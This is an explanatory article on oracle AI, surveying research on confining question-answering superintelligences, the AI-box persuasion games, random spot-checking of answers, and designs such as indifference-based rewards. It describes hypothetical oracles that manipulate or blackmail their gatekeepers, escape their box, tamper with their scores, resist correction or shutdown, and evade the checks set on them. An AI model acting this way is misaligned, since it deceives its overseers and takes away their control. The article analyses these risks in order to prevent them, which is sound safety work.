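# Oracle AI: how question-answering systems could manipulate people or chase accuracy at any cost, and designs meant to prevent it

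## What an oracle AI is and the two ways it can fail

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that acts on the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery and runs no programs on other computers, so it can affect events only through the people who read its answers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines whether restricting a superintelligence to answering questions could keep it under control. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task.

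Restricting an AI to answering questions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because giving an answer is itself an action. Even if the confinement is perfect, as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume for the sake of argument in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, the AI can still affect the world, though only through its answers. Most work on oracles concerns two failures that follow from this. An oracle may manipulate the people who read its answers, and an oracle built to be accurate may pursue accuracy by harmful means, such as gathering resources or making its own predictions come true.

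### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AIs into four "castes", summarised for a reading group in Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An electricity company that wants fewer blackouts could ask an *oracle* which power lines are most likely to fail this winter, and the oracle would return a list. The company could order a *genie* to strengthen the weak lines, and the genie would do so and then wait for another command. A *sovereign* would act without orders in pursuit of a long-range aim, such as keeping the region supplied, and would decide for itself what that required. A *tool*, unlike the other three, is not designed to pursue goals. A route planner, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in the program depends on whether the driver takes it.

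An oracle can therefore be a tool, or it can be a goal-directed agent whose only permitted act is to answer. Bostrom allows for both. The other distinctions are also blurred. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, classes oracles as a subtype of genie, while Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a genie by the limited scope of its orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom thought that each caste could more or less emulate the others. If an electricity company asks its oracle every morning what the repair crews should do, and obeys without checking, the oracle is in effect a genie that acts through the crews. The company could also use a genie as an oracle by cutting it off from all machinery and asking it for blueprints. When people use an oracle as intended, a human decides whether to act on its answer. Grace treats this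 oversight as a separate dimension from the degree to which a system pursues goals.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that a very capable oracle could not be a mere tool. A hard question has an enormous number of possible answers, so something has to guide the system towards the right one by choosing what to look up, which methods to try and when to drop a line of thought. He argued that this guidance is the pursuit of a goal, and thought people overlook it because telling someone the time does not feel like wanting anything. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, added that developers might be unable to produce a superintelligence without giving it goals at some stage. If they then failed to remove those goals, the people using the "tool" would end up carrying them out. He judged a tool only slightly safer than a free agent, and thought the oracle was a more sensible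 approach to study.

Yudkowsky's argument proves less than it seems to. A pocket calculator, which Bostrom counts as a narrow superintelligent oracle, also picks one right answer out of countless wrong ones, yet it doesn't try to acquire more computing power. Selecting for correct answers within a computation doesn't by itself make a system act on the world outside it. Whether a general question-answerer would do so depends on how its makers build and train it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid the dispute by assuming the worst case. They model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent maximiser of reward, reasoning that a design that is safe against such a system will be safe against weaker ones.

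### Why people wanted one

An oracle is attractive because it seems to offer a superintelligence's knowledge without the risk of its actions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes the usual argument that a system which forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own could be safer and still useful for many purposes.

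Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argued that a system without access to factories or machinery has far fewer ways to do harm, even if it can still persuade people. He also argued that people who agree about little else can agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own conflicting values into an autonomous AI, but they would all describe a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers questions accurately. Armstrong inferred from the length of the descriptions that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle, though he warned against taking this rough measure of difficulty too literally.

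The weak point is the phrase "answers questions accurately". A question such as "how should we reduce poverty?" has many true answers, and choosing among them takes some standard of what matters. Luke Muehlhauser, working from a draft by Daniel Dewey, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Armstrong's, LessWrong reports. He argued that an intelligent agent with goals can affect the world deeply even through a narrow channel, so an oracle of that kind is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could arrange that could build a safe autonomous AI instead, so if Muehlhauser is right, oracles save no work. They are worth having only if a system can have goals that fall short of human values and still gain nothing by misusing its answers. Researchers have since proposed designs meant to achieve this.

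Experience with genies has made the caution behind oracles look reasonable. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) applies the word to current AI agents, which take a task and carry it out. In April 2026, one such agent deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to fix a problem in routine work. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model that was taking a hacking test in an isolated environment got onto the internet and into another company's systems. An oracle could only have proposed the deletion, and someone could have refused. This protection works only if the person reading the answer can judge it, and both ways an oracle can fail involve that judgment.

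### Manipulation, and accuracy at any cost

*Manipulation* means choosing an answer for its effect on the reader or the world rather than for its truth or usefulness. Suppose a hospital scores its oracle by how satisfied doctors are with its replies. A doctor asks whether a treatment she favours will help a patient, and the evidence suggests a 40% chance. A reply that describes the successes at length and mentions the failures only in the last line will earn a higher rating than "40%, probably not". Every sentence in that reply may be true, but it is still manipulative because the oracle slanted it to win the doctor over.

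Armstrong and O'Rourke list cruder methods that a highly capable oracle might use to gain more control, including feigned benevolence, bribery and blackmail. They also give a mild example already in everyday use, news aggregators that keep their users by showing them stories that reinforce their views. A system can manipulate people without malice or great intelligence, as long as its score depends on how they react.

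The other failure arises from the harmless-sounding instruction to be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If it publishes a probability of 90%, frightened readers empty their accounts and the run becomes 90% likely. If it publishes 10%, they stay calm and the run is only 10% likely. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the one that makes a run less likely.

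A *self-confirming prediction*, or *fixed point*, is a forecast that is accurate once its own effect is counted. It is harmless when publishing it has no effect on the outcome, as with a forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow. The problem arises when several different forecasts would each come true if published, because whoever picks the forecast then picks the outcome.

The two failures can occur together or separately. Manipulation is one way an oracle could pursue accuracy, as it would if it frightened depositors to make its prediction about the bank come true. But an oracle can also flatter a doctor for reasons unrelated to accuracy, and it could in principle pursue accuracy by seizing computers without persuading anybody.

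Ordinary error and misuse by the owner are different from both failures. An oracle with poor data may put the run at 30% when the evidence supports 10%, and better data or a better model will shrink that mistake. Greater capability makes manipulation worse, because a system that understands its readers well can predict which wording will sway them. In a case of misuse, someone may ask a truthful oracle how to ruin a competitor, and it may tell him. Bostrom and Armstrong both acknowledge that danger, but the oracle is working as intended, and the remedy is to decide who may ask it what. A rough test for manipulation is whether the system would have given the same answer if nobody were going to read it. An honest mistake passes this test, and so does a truthful answer to a malicious owner.

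### Objectives, rewards and incentives

An *objective* is the standard by which a system's outputs count as better or worse, and *reward* is the number that records how well a particular output did. Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. The hospital, for example, wanted sound advice but scored satisfaction. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects the standard way of building AI to become increasingly untenable because objectives are hard to specify completely and correctly.

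A system has an *incentive* to behave in some way if doing so would raise its reward. The incentive depends only on how the system is scored, so the system may never discover the behaviour or act on it. Much of the argument about oracles is over how far an incentive justifies concluding that a system will do both.

How far ahead an oracle has an incentive to plan depends on the *episode*, the period its reward covers. An episode is usually one question and its scoring. If the question is which company's shares will do best over the next week, the episode ends when the week is over and the scorer has compared the answer with the market. An episode this short removes the incentive to shape this week's answer so as to get easier questions next month. The oracle could still gain by using its forecast to influence the share price, because a week gives investors ample time to read the forecast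 and bid up the price.

*Convergent instrumental goals* are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Yudkowsky argued that a goal of answering questions must produce such subgoals, including improving the system's own code and acquiring information. LessWrong extends the argument: more computing power would make answers more accurate, so an oracle might conclude that it should turn all the matter outside its box into computers, killing everyone. The argument is informal, and it works only if the system plans about the world beyond the question, has some way to act on the plan, and has an objective that is never fully satisfied. Accuracy can fairly easily be such an objective, because one more decimal place is nearly always possible.

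Accuracy is also prone to becoming a *self-referential objective*, one whose value depends on the system's own answers or score. The plainest example is the goal of being proved right. A system can meet that goal by adjusting its answer to fit the event, as its designers intended, or by changing the event to fit its answer.

### Scoring a forecast

Designers who want honest forecasts can use a *proper scoring rule*, a well-tested way of scoring forecasts that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. If $S(p,q)$ is the score a forecaster expects from reporting $p$ while believing $q$, the rule is proper when $S(q,q) \ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, and strictly proper when any report other than $q$ does worse. An AI's "belief" here means the probability it assigns to the event. Oesterheld and colleagues explicitly assume that a model has such beliefs.

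Squared error is the simplest case. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the reported probability, so lower is better. For a forecaster who believes rain tomorrow has a 70% chance, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Loss if it rains | Loss if it stays dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
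| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The expected loss in the 70% row, for example, is $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 90% lowers the loss a little when it rains but raises it a lot when it does not. Hedging to 50% gives the same expected loss as exaggerating to 90%. If the rule used the plain difference between report and outcome instead of its square, it would no longer reward honesty. An honest 70% would have an expected loss of 0.42 and a false 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to claim certainty.

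For belief $q$ and report $r$, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first part, $(r-q)^2$, is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero when the oracle reports honestly. The second part, $q(1-q)$, measures how uncertain the event is. At 70% it is 0.21, and nothing the oracle says about tomorrow's weather can lower it.

Squared error also works for quantities such as a share price, where the best report is the expected value. Another strictly proper rule gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this score is the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models. Developers therefore already use strictly proper rules heavily, and these rules look like a natural objective for an oracle.

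They assume that the report does not affect the outcome. A forecast does not change whether it rains, so $q$ stays fixed while the forecaster chooses $r$. Suppose instead that the event is a bank run, which the forecaster believes would be 70% likely if it published 70% and 90% likely if it published 90%. Both reports are honest, because each matches what the forecaster would believe after publishing it, so the penalty for misreporting is zero either way. But the 70% report still has an expected loss of 0.21, while the 90% report has an expected loss of only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The difference comes entirely from the second part of the formula, the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster reduces by making the bank more likely to fail.

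## A confined superintelligence that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine ways to control an oracle in the hardest case, where it is far more intelligent than the people who question it and they cannot be sure of its goals. Physical confinement prevents much of the harm such a system could do, but the system can still influence people through its answers. Much of the paper is therefore about the people who receive those answers and the system's motives.

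### The box

The oracle they assumed is a self-contained computer system whose background knowledge sits in a separate module that it can read but not alter. The module might hold a small specialist database for a narrow question, or a large part of human knowledge for a question such as how to cure AIDS. Researchers enter a question, and the system computes an answer and outputs it through a single channel. The operators then reset the system before asking the next question.

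In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong describes how an oracle could be physically confined. The box could be a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, inside a concrete bunker with explosives around it that a guard can set off. He prefers simple barriers such as walls to advanced electronic locks, because an oracle might find a way to hack a lock but, having no limbs, couldn't break down a wall.

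Operators could also restrict what the oracle knows. They might run it inside a simulated world, or several nested ones, so that a system that broke out of one simulation would only reach the next. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for controlling advanced AI, reports that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded this was not very promising. Rationing the oracle's information is also harder than it sounds, because every question reveals some information. A request for a better battery reveals something about the asker's industry, language and state of knowledge, and a superintelligence could infer more from it than the asker would expect.

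No confinement can completely seal off a useful AI. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy quote, pointed out that an AI is useful only if people can at least observe it, and that observing it lets information out.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Even if the confinement works, the designers still have to specify what they want from the oracle. Asking for accurate answers is not enough, because an answer must also be informative. If a city asks what will happen when it closes its main bridge for repairs, the oracle could reply that some people will change their plans, which is almost certainly correct but useless. It could also list the effect on each of two million journeys, which no official would have time to read.

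A proper scoring rule helps only after someone has chosen a set of outcomes to predict, such as whether the average delay will exceed twenty minutes, and the city's original question doesn't include one. If the oracle chooses the outcomes, it also chooses which facts the officials see. It could report the shopkeepers' losses and leave out the delays to ambulances.

The designers might instead score how informative the officials found the reply. That score would have the same fault as the hospital's satisfaction score, because the officials can't notice that the reply leaves out a fact they have never heard of.

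### The people outside the box

The people confining an oracle can make mistakes or take risks even if it never schemes against them. A technician may connect the wrong cable, or a researcher may misjudge how capable the system has become. People ambitious enough to build a superintelligence may want more from it than answers. A team that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skip checks that slow it down. *Thinking inside the box* treats error, ambition and competition as weaknesses separate from the danger that the oracle will manipulate its keepers.

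Armstrong suggests picturing the oracle as a committee of extremely clever and persuasive people who think at high speed and cooperate perfectly. Choosing honest and kind gatekeepers wouldn't prevent manipulation, because the oracle could appeal to their kindness as easily as to another person's greed. The oracle might also never need to ask for release. Armstrong notes that it could become so important to the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off.

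Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate this last worry with a much simpler program, APACHE, an expert system built from specialists' knowledge to give doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust it, they may start following its recommendations automatically, and a colleague who disagrees may find those recommendations increasingly hard to challenge. The program then in effect makes the clinical decisions, although doctors remain formally responsible for them. Avoiding blame is another reason to defer. Officials often follow procedure to the letter because it protects them if things go wrong, and following a superintelligence's advice would protect them even more.

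Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, describes the end of this process as an AI that is confined in theory but in control in practice. His example is a corporate adviser whose advice has never been wrong, so no employee will risk their job by going against it. These scenarios are hypothetical, but they require much weaker assumptions than a dramatic escape does. The adviser only has to be right often enough that checking its work seems like a waste of money.

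### The AI-box experiments

Nobody can test whether a superintelligence could talk a determined gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky tried a weaker version by playing the confined AI himself with two human gatekeepers, and both let him out. The first, in March 2002, was a volunteer who doubted that any argument could move him. They had to talk for at least two hours in a private text chat, and Yudkowsky would pay him $10 if he kept the AI in its box. In July Yudkowsky repeated the exercise with someone else for $20.

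All the players agreed to reveal only the result. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, reported three more rounds, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost the next two and then stopped. In total he won three of five rounds, a figure Armstrong cites as a sign of how vulnerable people are.

Five games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample. In the first two games Yudkowsky chose opponents who said they could not imagine being persuaded, while in the last three he thought his opponents were mostly curious, and the stakes were far higher. The losses could be due to the money, the different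 opponents or luck. Because the conversations are secret, outsiders cannot judge how seriously the gatekeepers took their part.

Other people have played the game since, with mixed results. A gatekeeper reported losing in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, while the AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*.

The rules that Yudkowsky drew up after his first two games also make it hard to apply the results to a real laboratory. The gatekeeper decides alone and may not talk to friends. If he asks to test something the AI has offered, the person playing the AI dictates the result. A commenter on the second replay said that with a real AI he would think overnight and consult other people. Other rules favour the gatekeeper. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking him does not count, and neither does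 getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee that had to agree unanimously, but he did not run that version.

If the reports are honest, the games are evidence that some people who feel sure no argument could move them are wrong. That is a good reason not to make a safety plan depend on one confident gatekeeper. The games don't show how often a group with written procedures would give way, or how much better than Yudkowsky a superintelligence would be at persuading gatekeepers.

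### Which questions to ask

If an oracle's answers are dangerous, operators can reduce the danger by choosing their questions carefully. *Thinking inside the box* separates predictions from problems. "How many people in this district will catch malaria next year?" asks for a prediction, which operators can check against next year's medical records. "How can the district get rid of malaria?" poses a problem, and the answer is a plan. The oracle then acts through whoever carries out the plan, and they may not understand what the steps are for. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a related point from Yudkowsky, that if the best plan is beyond human comprehension, reading it carefully won't help, so the system that produced it needs to be safe already.

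Predictions can also do harm, because publishing one can change the outcome, as with the bank run. But an operator can tell what kind of answer to expect and reject anything else.

The paper also advises asking questions with narrow answers that people can check and whose consequences they can undo. The malaria programme might ask which of two existing mosquito nets will last longer in a humid climate. Staff can test the answer by hanging up both nets, and if the oracle is wrong they can buy the other kind next year. Releasing a genetically altered mosquito on the oracle's advice would meet none of these conditions, because it would affect a whole ecosystem, the effects might take decades to appear, and nobody could recapture the insects.

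Yampolskiy proposed a stricter version that answers only "safe questions", which a human could answer without a superintelligence's help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which one to pursue first. He argued that the oracle wouldn't change the final outcome, because the researcher could have found the better treatment anyway, only later. This assumes that the researcher would have tested both. If the money runs out after the first trial, the oracle's advice determines which treatment patients receive.

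It is best for operators to avoid long conversations with the oracle altogether, because with each exchange it learns more about them and gets another chance to influence them. An operator who asks one question, then leaves to discuss the answer with colleagues, is much harder to manipulate than one who stays to argue. Limiting the oracle to very short answers would reduce the risk further, but would also make it less useful.

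Following all this advice would make an oracle much less useful, because the questions people most want to ask a superintelligence are about broad problems. People could probably solve narrower ones, such as how to make mosquito nets more durable, without a superintelligence.

### Checking answers at random

Operators cannot verify every answer, so *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes checking a sample. Operators would ask only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, then pick perhaps a thousand of the answers at random and check them exhaustively. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that could work out in advance which questions were tests could be truthful on those and lie on the rest.

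Suppose a fraction $p$ of the answers is wrong. A randomly chosen answer is right with probability $1-p$, so the chance that 1,000 checks find no error is about $(1-p)^{1000}$.

| True share of wrong answers | Chance that 1,000 checks find none |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |

If testers check a thousand randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. With an error rate of 0.3% or more, they would get a clean result at most about one time in twenty. This is true even if the errors aren't scattered at random. As Armstrong noted, the bound is about the same whether the oracle has answered ten thousand questions or ten million.

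The number of errors that the test could miss grows with the number of questions. At an error rate of 0.3%, ten thousand answers could include 30 wrong ones, and a million could include 3,000. That may be tolerable for ordinary mistakes but not for deliberate sabotage, because one bad answer might be enough. If the oracle plants a single false answer among ten thousand, a sample of 1,000 has a 10% chance of catching it. Among a million answers, the chance falls to 0.1%. Armstrong hoped that the risk of being caught would push an oracle towards better behaviour, but that deterrent depends on the share of answers checked, which would soon be tiny for an oracle that answers many questions.

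The 0.3% figure is also valid only if a check always finds the error. If the checkers spot only half of the wrong answers, a clean result supports a bound of only about 0.6%. The bound also applies only to the pool of questions from which the testers drew their sample. Suppose the operators ask the oracle 10,000 questions, and 1,000 of them are plainly too hard for any human to verify. An oracle that answered the other 9,000 correctly and lied on all of the hard ones would pass every check with an error rate of 10%. Asking only questions that people can solve closes this gap, but if one team needs a week to check each answer, a thousand checks will take it about nineteen years.

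Armstrong considered two other tests. Operators could place something the oracle values, such as extra computing resources, where it is forbidden to go, and see whether the oracle takes it. He thought this trap would be useful early in development but nearly worthless against a superintelligence, which would recognise it. Operators could also put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. A lie would go unnoticed only if they all told the same one, and without communicating they could more easily agree on the truth. For this to work the oracles must differ, ideally each with motives the others don't know. Several systems trained to please the same reviewers might easily converge on the same flattering falsehood.

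### Giving the oracle safer motives

Because checks and confinement are so unreliable, Armstrong expected the largest gains from shaping the oracle's goals. In his view, rewarding a system for good behavior is far easier than writing out its goals in full and getting them right, but written goals are easier to inspect, whereas nobody can be sure what a system has learned from rewards.

Explicit rules can fail when they depend on words that people never think to define. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system whose moral rules permit it to kill someone painlessly, to achieve some other good, if that person would die within a microsecond anyway. If the system could redefine its units of time so that a lifetime counted as a microsecond, it could kill anyone under this rule. Even "stay in the box" needs a definition of the oracle that covers copies of its code, slightly altered copies,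 and separate programs that together behave as it does.

Training by reward avoids the definitions but creates a different problem if the reward comes from human approval, because reviewers can only approve of what looks right to them. Suppose that on difficult medical questions they approve 60% of confident wrong answers and 50% of correct answers that admit to doubt. Training would then favour the confident wrong answers, even though no reviewer wanted that and the designers never mentioned persuasion. Good behaviour during training is weak evidence that an oracle is truthful, because an oracle that optimises for truth and one that optimises for approval will give the same answers whenever reviewers can tell right from wrong. Their answers will differ on the questions reviewers can't judge, which are the ones people needed the oracle for.

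One of the proposals in *Thinking inside the box* goes directly at the incentive to manipulate. If an oracle is indifferent to whether anyone reads its answer, it gains nothing by choosing words for their effect on a reader. Designers could produce this indifference by adjusting the reward. Let $U$ be the oracle's original reward and $a$ its answer. When somebody reads the answer, the oracle receives

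$$U + E[U \mid a, \text{unread}] - E[U \mid a, \text{read}]$$

where $E$ stands for the expected value. On average, the adjustment cancels whatever the answer gained or lost by being read. Take a slanted answer worth 5 points if it goes unread and 9 if it is read, because it wins the reader over, and a plain answer worth 6 in both cases. An ordinary reward maximiser that expects a reader will choose the slanted answer. The adjustment takes 4 points off that answer when someone reads it, so it is worth 5 either way and the plain answer wins.

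The method requires a sensible way to score an answer that no human has seen, and a way to build the adjustment into the system's actual goals. Training on approval meets neither condition. Indifference also doesn't prevent harm from a plain, truthful answer that happens to be dangerous. But it removes a motive for manipulation instead of guarding against the results, and Armstrong later developed it into the counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

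### Safer than an agent, and still dangerous

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom described their survey of control methods as generally discouraging. They wanted physical confinement in every case but thought it was never enough on its own, and they judged the other methods inadequate, problematic or dangerous in themselves. They still concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an unrestricted AI, partly because confinement makes many of the other precautions work better.

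That comparison is hard to fault for a given system. It is a less reliable guide to what people should build, because they may switch on a system they would otherwise have left alone if they can confine it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that ready-made confinement software could give research teams a false sense of having done their duty.

A later objection applies even if confinement works. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that one cautious group's containment of its AI may do little good if another group later frees its own on purpose. A group might do so to keep up with competitors. Trading firms already use algorithms that act in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and a firm that used its AI only as an adviser would lose to one that let its AI act. Armed forces face the same pressure when they have seconds to respond to a missile.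 Sotala and Yampolskiy add that someone close to death might rationally release a dangerous AI for a small chance of survival, and that some designers may simply think an advanced mind ought to be free. They considered oracles a useful stepping stone but not a solution, since owners can turn one into an agent fairly easily and many will want to.

Defenders of oracles can answer that a safe one might give its developers the time or power to deal with other developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Holden Karnofsky suggested the first team with a tool-like oracle could use it to become powerful enough to prevent the creation of other advanced AIs. *An AI-in-a-box success model* makes the more cautious case that more kinds of AI may be safe to use as oracles than to release, so developers might build a safe oracle in time to compete with unsafe systems.

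Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the team would have to ask. Answering "How do we stop every rival project?" means solving a problem rather than making a prediction. The answer would be a broad plan, hard to test in advance and probably impossible to reverse, which is the kind of answer operators should avoid under the 2012 advice. A team that kept to narrow, checkable questions would be safer, but it might learn too little to hold anyone else back.

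The reply also depends on a period when few groups have such systems, which has become harder to assume. Companies already sell AI agents that act without waiting for approval. In the forum discussion *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, the designer of an earlier multilevel boxing scheme conceded that most of the scheme's ideas were unlikely to work now that so many chat systems run at once and anyone can download open-weight models and run them outside a box.

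## An oracle rewarded for nothing but accuracy

An oracle rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to harm people as an end in itself, but it may still have reasons to acquire computers, avoid hard questions, make the world easier to predict or tamper with its own score. Each of these follows from the goal of accuracy in a few steps, but only under certain premises, and a designer can try to make those premises false.

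### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859 with consequences for the spacing of the prime numbers. According to the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program designed to solve it might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Around 1990 Minsky made much the same point about a machine trying to play perfect chess. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, credits him only as a possible origin. In its version, which Bostrom also tells in *Superintelligence*, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

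The reasoning starts from the scoring rule. Suppose the oracle thinks the hypothesis is 90% likely to be true. With squared error, its expected loss is $q(1-q)$, or 0.09. It could now run a large computation that would leave it with a new probability, $Q$. On average $Q$ must equal $q$, because an oracle that expected to become more confident should be more confident already. The expected loss after the computation is therefore

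$$E[Q(1-Q)] = q(1-q) - \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(Q)$, the variance, measures how far the computation is likely to move the oracle's belief. A variance is never negative, so free information never makes the expected loss worse, and it improves it whenever the result might change the oracle's mind. If the computation would leave the oracle at 98% five times in six and at 50% one time in six, the variance is 0.032 and the expected loss falls from 0.09 to 0.058.

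The same formula applies to each further computation until the oracle is completely certain. Even finding a proof doesn't end the process, because the oracle might have made a mistake in checking it. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips, which might count them forever because it could never be quite sure of the total. The gains shrink, with a move from 99.9% to 99.99% certainty adding only about 0.0009, but an oracle rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to forgo even a tiny gain.

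Designers could subtract 0.001 from the oracle's reward for every extra day of computing. The oracle would then stop once another day's work would add less than that to its reward. The penalty would have to cover everything the oracle could use, including machines its owners had never thought to meter.

The formula proves that more computing is worth having, but not that an oracle will try to get it. To try, the oracle has to plan, comparing the consequences of different outputs instead of just calculating. It also has to know that it is a program running on hardware and that someone could supply more. And the question has to stay open long enough for the new hardware to arrive. An oracle in a box couldn't buy computers, but it could reply that the problem needs a machine a thousand times larger and include plans for building it. That reply might be honest and useful, but an oracle that cares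 only about accuracy has a reason to send it even when the larger machine would barely help.

### Easier questions, a simpler world and a better score

Bostrom also warned that an oracle might steer its users towards easy, useless questions, or simplify the world to make questions about it easier, the writer Gwern Branwen reports in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

Suppose a transport ministry's oracle can forecast with 99% confidence whether tomorrow's traffic will be heavy, but with only 60% confidence whether a new railway will pay for itself. Its expected losses on the two questions are about 0.01 and 0.24. Each time the ministry asks about traffic instead of the railway, the oracle lowers its expected loss by 0.23, far more than it could by forecasting traffic better. A helpful reply about the railway will probably lead to more questions about railways. If the oracle's objective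 covers all its future answers, it may score better by giving a dull, hedged reply that makes the officials lose interest.

An oracle could simplify the world by making a self-confirming prediction, as with the bank run, and it would gain from that even if it were rewarded only for its current answer.

Tampering with the score would be the most direct method. A computer compares each answer with the outcome and records a number, and an oracle able to change that number could earn a perfect score without answering anything correctly. Whether it would gain by doing so depends on its goal. An oracle that aims for a high score would gain, but one that aims for true answers would not, because changing the record doesn't make an answer true. As with training on approval, designers can't easily tell from good answers which goal a system has learned. A system that took control of its score would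 still have a reason to stop its operators from correcting the record or switching the system off.

| What the oracle would seek | Must its goal outlast the question? | What it must know about its situation |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Not if the question has no deadline | It runs on hardware, and someone could supply more |
| Easier questions | Yes | Its answers affect what people ask next |
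| A simpler world | Not if the event happens before scoring | People will read the answer and react |
| Control of its score | No | How the scoring works and how to influence it |

All four also need planning, but training can sometimes replace both planning and self-knowledge. Suppose the ministry's developers adjust the oracle every month according to its total accuracy for that month. The adjustments will strengthen whatever habits tend to precede an accurate month, even if the oracle doesn't understand why they help. One of those habits could be giving answers so dull that officials stop asking about railways.

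### Whether answering takes goals at all

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected to the starting point of this reasoning. He was then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He complained that its researchers simply assumed a general AI would be an agent, and that even their discussions of oracles pictured an agent trapped in a box.

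His alternative was a "tool" that calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and then displays the result for a person to consider. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't score whether the driver believes the route it displays, and he concluded that nothing in such a program would lead it to trick anyone. This argument doesn't depend on how intelligent the tool is, which makes it better than the claim that tools are too simple to be dangerous. A far better route search would still only compare routes, and misleading the driver wouldn't improve any route's score.

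Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to computing power and data. If a tool could answer better with more data, it could print out what data it needed and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Developers could even use a tool to improve its own design, provided the process stopped after a set number of rounds and produced another tool. He acknowledged that someone might build an agent anyway in a race for power, but thought that called for security measures against reckless people. Yudkowsky had argued earlier that a system needs goals to search for answers. Karnofsky found this too vague to count against tools, since existing software already searches hard and only displays what it finds.

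Yudkowsky replied later that year that both of Karnofsky's instructions hide most of the difficulty. On hard problems, a program can't find the best action by scoring every possible one, because there are too many. His example was the Rubik's Cube. It took researchers about fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. They did this by inventing new methods and writing new code. A tool that outdid human researchers on such problems would have to do the same. It would be searching for better ways to search, and its makers couldn't predict its behaviour from the phrase "it calculates the best action".

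The instruction to display the result is harder still. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer, people may be unable to check the claim. They will want an explanation, and the program has to choose one from countless possibilities. If it picks the explanation that it predicts will give the user the most accurate beliefs, it is choosing words for their effect on a reader. If it picks whichever explanation leads to the best result by the user's own stated measure, the outcome may be worse. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain, and the patient despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

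A similar ambiguity affects the program's predictions. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of Karnofsky's critique, asked whether a tool would predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action. These can be very different. In the patient's case, the program scores well only if its prediction includes the effect of its own message on him. If it predicts only what each treatment would do once someone administered it, the message doesn't affect the score.

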